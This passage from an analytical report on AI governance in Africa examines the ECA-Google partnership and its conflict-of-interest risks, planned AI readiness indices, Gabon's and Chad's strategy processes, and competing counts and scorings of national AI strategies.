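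In April 2026, four years after the centre opened, the Congolese telecommunications minister, Léon Juste Ibombo, welcomed a Russian commitment to pay for the project's third and fourth phases, according to TechAfrica News' *Congo and Russia Strengthen Digital and AI Cooperation During High-Level Meeting* (2026). The plan involves Sberbank, a state-controlled Russian bank, and uses a debt conversion, in which a creditor usually lets a country spend what it owes on an agreed project. The centre was to roll out training programmes once the project was complete. The two governments were still working on final approval, and the centre may come to depend on Russia to fund its next stage.

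### A common position for UN negotiations

African governments can bargain better at the UN if they agree beforehand on what they want. ECA brings them together with experts, companies and civil society, and the meetings end in a declaration that diplomats can use. For the Global Digital Compact, it held the first regional consultation in Cape Town in July 2023 with representatives of 32 member states. Sessions on data governance, private-sector partnerships and young people followed, and the resulting African declaration had eight themes. ECA used the same method for AI in 2026, when it convened the regional dialogue that led to the Addis Ababa declaration.

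Thirty-two of ECA's 54 member governments sent people to Cape Town. The absence of the other 22 matters if their ministries later have to defend a text they had no part in writing.

The African declaration's effect on the final Compact is difficult to trace. The Compact covers AI and data governance, but governments in other regions also wanted those subjects included. A commitment that appeared first in the declaration and then, in similar words, in the Compact would be better evidence, but ECA's summary of the process gives no example of one.

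### What ECA and Google do together

ECA and Google signed a loosely worded memorandum of understanding in February 2024, in which they "will endeavor" to help startups, teach computer science and improve cybersecurity. ECA says the work follows both the African Union's digital transformation strategy and Google's "Digital Sprinters Framework". The memorandum also covers research on AI policy, which ECA describes as supplying policymakers and regulators with best practices, "policy blueprints" and regulatory frameworks for AI and cloud computing.

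In May 2025 ECA and Google announced "AI Sprinters" (in full, *Capturing the Economic Opportunity of AI in Emerging Markets*), a course for ministry officials and members of parliament. According to UNECA's *ECA and Google partner to unlock Africa's AI potential* (2025), the course teaches the basics of AI and cloud computing, then offers frameworks for assessing a country's AI readiness and writing responsible AI policies.

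That November, ECA and Doron Avni, Google's vice president for government affairs and public policy in emerging markets, reviewed the partnership. UNECA's *ECA and Google deepen strategic collaboration* (2025) reports that joint workshops and other events had supported 1,000 representatives of member states in "navigating emerging AI technologies". This figure is again a measure of output, and it is vague, since a representative could have sat through one talk or taken a whole course.

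The review also marked the start of the Regional Data Commons for Africa, which ECA leads with the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs. The project is meant to address the continent's fragmented datasets by joining official statistics in one system, built with Google's technology, and automatically generating policy briefs from it. Google.org is contributing $750,000, part of $2.25 million for African public data.

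The $750,000 comes to less than $14,000 for each of the 54 countries. It may pay for the central system, but it can't fix the problems in many statistical offices, and poor figures could mislead a minister more when they are neatly displayed. The automatic briefs could also mislead if nobody checks them. Still, this is probably the most useful part of the partnership, because if it works, governments will have better evidence for their decisions, including those about AI.

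### Should a vendor teach its regulators?

Google sells AI and cloud services to governments. Some of the officials who take its course may later have to regulate the company or choose between its bid and a competitor's. An official's decision on whether hospital records may leave the country, for example, could be worth money to Google. A course could influence that decision by treating low cloud use as the problem to solve, even if everything it taught were true. ECA describes "AI Sprinters" as a way to address barriers to AI and cloud adoption, including a lack of "regulatory clarity". Clear rules can be strict, but a company selling these services would obviously prefer lenient ones.

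ECA's account of the UN work is more concerning. It says that its "shared AI policy-making advocacy" with Google "contributed directly" to Africa's common positions, notably the Cotonou Declaration of 2025, which came out of an African review of two decades of UN digital policy. ECA presents this as an achievement, but the claim may be exaggerated, since ECA doesn't identify a passage that the partnership changed. If the claim is true, a foreign company helped shape the position that African states took into negotiations over the rules for its own industry.

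Neither ECA nor Google addressed this objection when they announced the memorandum, the course and the data project. Claver Gatete praised Google for helping to improve connectivity and support African entrepreneurs. Avni said that Google wanted to train people to build AI as well as use it, and called this "AI for Africa, by Africa". Neither remark deals with what officials learn about regulation.

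A better defence of ECA's work with Google is that ECA can give only the help its budget allows, and any vendor, including Google, can easily take advantage of officials who know nothing about AI. Company engineers also know things that few civil servants do. ECA ran a workshop with Google's safety engineering centre for officials who manage sensitive national systems, and a large company's experience of real attacks is useful to them. Google's money doesn't buy anyone's vote either, since a member of parliament can take the course and still support a strict law.

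That defence works well for cybersecurity and robotics but much less well for a course on writing AI policy. Universities, data protection authorities and civil society groups could teach that subject without selling anything to the participants. ECA could also publish the course materials and keep companies out of the meetings where governments settle their negotiating positions. It already has a model in Brazzaville, where the research centre's statutes bar anyone with a conflict of interest in the digital sector from the board on which ECA sits.

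## How African readiness for AI is assessed

Seck gave his farewell lecture at ECA in May 2026, titled "From Opportunity to Risk: Are We Prepared for Africa's Technological Revolution?" According to ECA, he reviewed twenty years of digital progress, then discussed seven major risks, the gap between "policy ambition and practical delivery", and the commitments needed for sustainable digital transformation.

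ECA's summary doesn't name the seven risks or the commitments. The event page, ECA's *Farewell Lecture of Mactar Seck*, has an agenda attached but no lecture text or slides, and the video page, ECA's *Farewell Lecture & Tribute*, has no transcript. ECA's *Mactar's Farewell Lecture Agenda* allotted forty minutes to Seck and five to each of seven discussants, including Alison Gillwald of the University of Cape Town, Kenya's technology envoy Philip Thigo, the Gambian diplomat Muhammadou Kah and Lacina Koné of Smart Africa. ECA's summary doesn't report the discussants' responses.

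Seck's remarks in Chad that October suggest how he thinks a government can close the gap. UNECA, which still called him a section chief five months after the farewell, reported that he said the country's AI strategy would depend on inclusive governance, stronger national capacities and sustained public and private support. Chad would need to turn those conditions into named posts and budget lines before anyone could check whether it had met them.

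ECA wants more checking of this kind. In July 2026 it held a meeting on how to carry out the UN's twenty-year review of digital policy. The key messages in ECA's *Regional Consultation on WSIS+20 Outcomes Implementation* (2026) call for Africa to measure its digital transformation by action and impact, "not by the number of policies adopted", and for every country to report on the same indicators. Samuel Annim, who directs ECA's statistics centre, told the meeting that ECA's new digital roadmap would help bridge the implementation gap (ECA, 2026). Shared indicators could at least show how wide the gap is, but reporting on them won't give a ministry the money to pay its engineers.

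### ECA's planned readiness index

ECA also plans to publish an annual African AI Readiness and Maturity Index. *African AI Readiness and Maturity Data Stories*, an ECA pledge that the African Union Commission and the African Development Bank support, describes the plan. ECA and its partners would start by mapping the continent's AI policies, applications, computing power, language resources and research centres. Seck had asked for something similar in 2025, when he complained that nobody knew what AI projects were under way in Africa.

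The index would combine numerical indicators with document review, expert validation and consultations with each country. Each method can catch errors that the others miss. For example, a document review might find that a country has a data protection law, while a local expert might know that the authority that enforces it has no staff. Governments can correct mistakes during consultation, but they can also argue for a more favourable assessment. A separate module would cover national statistical offices and public data systems, including whether government databases can exchange information and protect privacy.

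ECA calls the index a tool for peer learning and better policy, "not a simple ranking". It wants governments to use the index to compare their readiness, find bottlenecks and coordinate investment. Chad, for example, might learn much more from how a neighbour with similar problems got its ministries to share data than from being told that it trails Egypt. ECA also relies on governments to take part voluntarily, and they may admit more weaknesses if they don't expect it to embarrass them.

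Stopping people from using the results to rank countries will be difficult. *Nigeria Ranks Best in Africa for AI Governance* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that Nigeria's government used the launch of a UNESCO readiness report in June 2026 to announce that the country ranked best in Africa for AI governance. ECA could make such announcements harder by publishing country profiles without an overall score.

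The timetable is tight. ECA planned to set up a team and refine the indicators by September 2026, then run pilots in some countries and sectors between October and December. It doesn't seem to have announced the start of any pilot by early December, though one may be under way. The first index is due in the first half of 2027, along with country profiles and a model framework for national AI strategies. These will come too late for the first drafts of many strategies but could help governments that are revising theirs.

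ECA says it will judge the index partly by the number of countries assessed and training events held. It will also look for evidence that the findings guide investment in data systems, which is a much better test. ECA led the drafting of Chad's strategy and will presumably also assess Chad, so the experts who validate that assessment should come from outside ECA.

### What followed Gabon's assessment

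Governments can use UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023) to assess their readiness for AI and apply UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI. It is a common framework that governments can adapt to their own circumstances, according to CADE's *Ghana launches UNESCO AI readiness assessment to guide ethical AI policy*. In Namibia the assessment produced legal, social, educational, economic and technical recommendations, according to a UNESCO official whom !Noabeb quoted for the national broadcaster.

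A government is supposed to write its strategy around the recommendations, and Kenya roughly did so. Its 2025 strategy drew on a UNESCO assessment, and officials also held interviews, focus groups and town hall meetings, according to the Global Center on AI Governance, a research and advisory organisation.

Gabon, which launched its UNESCO assessment in December 2023, was much slower. *Strengthening AI Governance in Africa*, an item in the newsletter of SUFE, a Chinese university, credits the assessment's recommendations with structuring the development of the national strategy. Yet in April 2026 an AI conference in Libreville still had a presentation of the readiness report on its programme, which UNECA published.

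Gabon's government formally began drafting the strategy only on 28 September 2026, thirty-three months after launching the assessment. Xinhua's *Gabon : lancement des travaux d'élaboration d'une stratégie nationale d'intelligence artificielle* (2026) reports that its partner this time was the UN Development Programme (UNDP). The work began with a three-day workshop where officials, companies, academics and civil society produced another diagnosis. Gabonactu's *Intelligence artificielle : Le Gabon élabore ses propres références* (2026) reports that UNDP supplied a method for agreeing on the country's needs.

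Neither outlet mentioned UNESCO's assessment in its coverage of the workshop. The participants may have had a copy, and there was good reason for a new assessment because AI had changed a lot since 2024. Still, if the earlier recommendations had structured the strategy, it is odd that Gabon needed a new diagnosis before it could start writing. By then, UNESCO, ECA and UNDP had each run or supported an AI event or assessment in the country, and some of that work probably overlapped.

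The experts at the workshop listed 22 challenges and 36 recommendations, according to Gabonactu's *Stratégie IA* (2026). The challenges included civil servants who resisted change and lacked equipment, and public bodies that had trouble sharing data. The digital economy minister, Mark-Alexandre Doumba, warned that AI would give the government faulty information if its data was faulty.

Gabonactu noted that this list was not yet a strategy. Whitehead reported that by 30 November Gabon had a draft and was about to finalise it. The strategy covers 2026 to 2030, so its first year is nearly over. The drafters had only two months to choose among 36 recommendations, far too many for a small administration to pursue at once.

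### How many countries have a strategy?

The best recent count of African countries with a national AI strategy is 17. It comes from a list the OECD compiled in April 2026, which has 18 entries because Zimbabwe appears twice, under 2023 and 2026. The 2023 entry is probably a mistake, since Onunwa and Shehu found Zimbabwe still drafting its strategy in October 2025. Seventeen is a little under a third of ECA's 54 member states.

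Other counts are lower, partly because they are older. In 2025 the Global Center on AI Governance counted at least eight countries with adopted strategies and five with strategies drafted or being drafted. At about the same time, the Carnegie Endowment, an American research organisation, found twelve national strategies and three national policies. *Understanding Africa's AI Governance Landscape!* (2026), an article in the Gambian newspaper The Point, gives Carnegie's figures. It ran in February 2026 but describes early 2025, so readers who assume the figures are current could wrongly conclude that Africa had made almost no progress in a year.

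Definitions of a national AI strategy also differ. The OECD lists Ethiopia among the countries with strategies, although the document Ethiopia adopted in 2024 is a national AI policy. Carnegie reported that Namibia published a strategy in early 2025, but Onunwa and Shehu listed it among the countries still drafting one that October, and the OECD left it off its list. Some of these disagreements may arise because a government can launch a document at a conference months before the cabinet approves it.

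A tally of national AI strategies could count Egypt twice, because its planning minister announced work with the OECD on a national AI strategy in September 2026, when the country already had one in force, according to *Egypt Begins OECD Work on a National AI Strategy* (Whitehead, 2026).

A count of countries with AI policies can also change quickly without any change in what a country can do. In October 2025, Onunwa and Shehu listed Chad among about 34 countries that had released no AI policy or roadmap. A year later Chad had a draft strategy running to 2035, though its hospitals and power stations can't have changed nearly as much in that time.

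### Scoring twenty countries

Onunwa and Shehu tried to assess more than the documents. They scored twenty countries out of 24 points on twelve criteria in four groups, or two points per criterion if all count equally.

- **Policy design:** whether the country has a finished strategy, how specific it is, and whether an institution is in charge of it.
- **Implementation capacity:** budgets, public participation and projects under way.
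- **Governance and accountability:** law, ethics and monitoring.
- **External engagement:** regional cooperation, international cooperation and foreign investment in AI.

Egypt and Ethiopia scored highest, with 20 points each. Kenya and Mauritius scored 19. Egypt has a national AI council and targets for one, three and five years, but no clear budget and no binding AI law. Ethiopia gave its AI institute 1.13 billion birr (about $7.7 million) in 2025, 42 percent more than the year before, but it had no clear indicators for its AI policy and no law specific to AI.

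Both countries could score so well despite these gaps because strengths elsewhere offset them. Foreign investment and law are separate criteria. If they carry equal weight, a country can make up for a lack of enforceable rules by attracting a data centre. That seems wrong for an index of governance, because a data centre does not help someone whom an algorithm has treated unfairly.

One-point differences in the index mean very little. Scorers have to judge, for example, whether public participation was "broad", and a slightly stricter scorer could have put Kenya above Ethiopia. Onunwa and Shehu present the index as a comparable baseline that can't capture every project or nuance.

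The index also measures something narrower than readiness, since none of its twelve criteria covers electricity, internet access or schooling. In August 2026 the World Bank told Ethiopia to adopt and adapt existing AI before pursuing more ambitious goals, citing weak digital infrastructure and skills shortages, according to *World Bank Tells Ethiopia to Adopt and Adapt AI* (Whitehead, 2026). This is consistent with Ethiopia's joint first place in the index, which reflects that its government had planned and funded AI policy better than most.

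Most countries shared weaknesses in funding, monitoring and law, and these are more informative than the ranking. Onunwa and Shehu found that most governments relied on donors or on general technology funds that officials could easily divert. Thirty-five African countries had data protection laws, but few had regulators able to audit an algorithm. Many governments wrote about ethics but made none of it binding.

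### What officials say gets in the way

The OECD reached similar conclusions after bringing together officials and experts from 12 African countries in Nairobi in March 2026, with support from the French development agency and the British foreign ministry. Participants also described unreliable funding, unfinished monitoring systems and regulators without technical staff. Their agreement with Onunwa and Shehu is fairly strong evidence of these problems, because Onunwa and Shehu relied mostly on published material, while the OECD consulted people who do the work.

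The officials also explained why projects stall after a promising start. An AI system needs monitoring, maintenance and retraining for as long as people use it, but the money and specialists often disappear when the pilot ends. Finance ministers must pay now for benefits that come much later, while aid is falling and other needs are pressing. Several ministries usually share responsibility for AI, and they have only begun to coordinate.

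An index could easily miss some of the obstacles. Many smallholders can't or won't pay for AI advice. In the discussion of farming, participants said farmers were more likely to use it if it came through people they already trusted, such as extension workers, who visit farms to give guidance. A country with good data and plenty of computing power could still fail to reach its farmers because it had cut the number of extension workers.

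These findings are also limited, because officials who hope for foreign support have a reason to stress the lack of money to donors and perhaps less reason to discuss poor management. The OECD doesn't report how many of the 12 countries raised each problem. It recommends regular exchanges between African policymakers so that they can learn from each other's attempts, which supports ECA's case for using its index for the same purpose.

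### Strategy or foundations first?

The Global Center on AI Governance worries that African governments are focusing on AI too early. Many are writing AI strategies on top of digital plans they never carried out, and this may draw attention away from other technologies that could do more good. The Center cites Zambia, whose strategy covers only 2024 to 2026 and divides the work into the first hundred days, the first year and the second year, while reliable power and rural internet take much longer to provide. It would prefer that governments use regulation to address problems specific to AI and include technology in their general development plans.

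The International Monetary Fund has given this view some economic support. In July 2026, it estimated that AI could raise sub-Saharan Africa's output by about 4 percent over ten years, but only if governments invest substantially in electricity, connectivity and digital skills, according to allAfrica's *Ai's Growth Potential in Africa Hinges On Electricity, Connectivity and Skills* (2026).

The usual reply is that a government needs a strategy to decide what to invest in. The Center accepts much of this, granting that a strategy can set priorities for spending on infrastructure and training and give investors more certainty about the rules. Kenya is the best example. Its government committed 152 billion shillings, about $1.1 billion, to its strategy by 2030, mainly for infrastructure, but it still has to turn that commitment into finished projects such as power lines.

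The Global Center on AI Governance has an interest in this argument because it could gain work if governments did more diagnosis before drafting AI strategies. By its own account, it led UNESCO readiness assessments in nine countries in 2024. But it also advises governments on AI policy, so it deserves some credit for questioning whether its clients need what it sells.

The objection holds for the most expensive foundations. Homes and clinics need electricity whether or not anyone uses AI, and an energy ministry knows this without an AI strategy. Gabon laid more than 200 kilometres of optical fibre between April and September 2026, before it had a draft strategy, and had already announced a second public data centre for 2027.

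Other decisions do need a plan for AI, and some must be made before everyone has electricity. These include which languages to record for training data, how much computing power to rent, and what a hospital must check before it buys diagnostic software. Foreign companies will sell that software in capital cities with good internet long before the countryside is connected. A short strategy could cover these choices and who will pay for them, and leave power lines and primary schools to the ministries that already run them.

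Chad is developing its data governance and AI strategies at the same time. It validated the first only a day before the workshop on its draft of the second. Setting data rules before AI is sensible, but one day is too short to find out whether the rules work. Zambia will soon have better evidence because its strategy ends at the end of 2026. The government could then publish which targets it met, which it missed, and how often the reason was a lack of power, money or staff.
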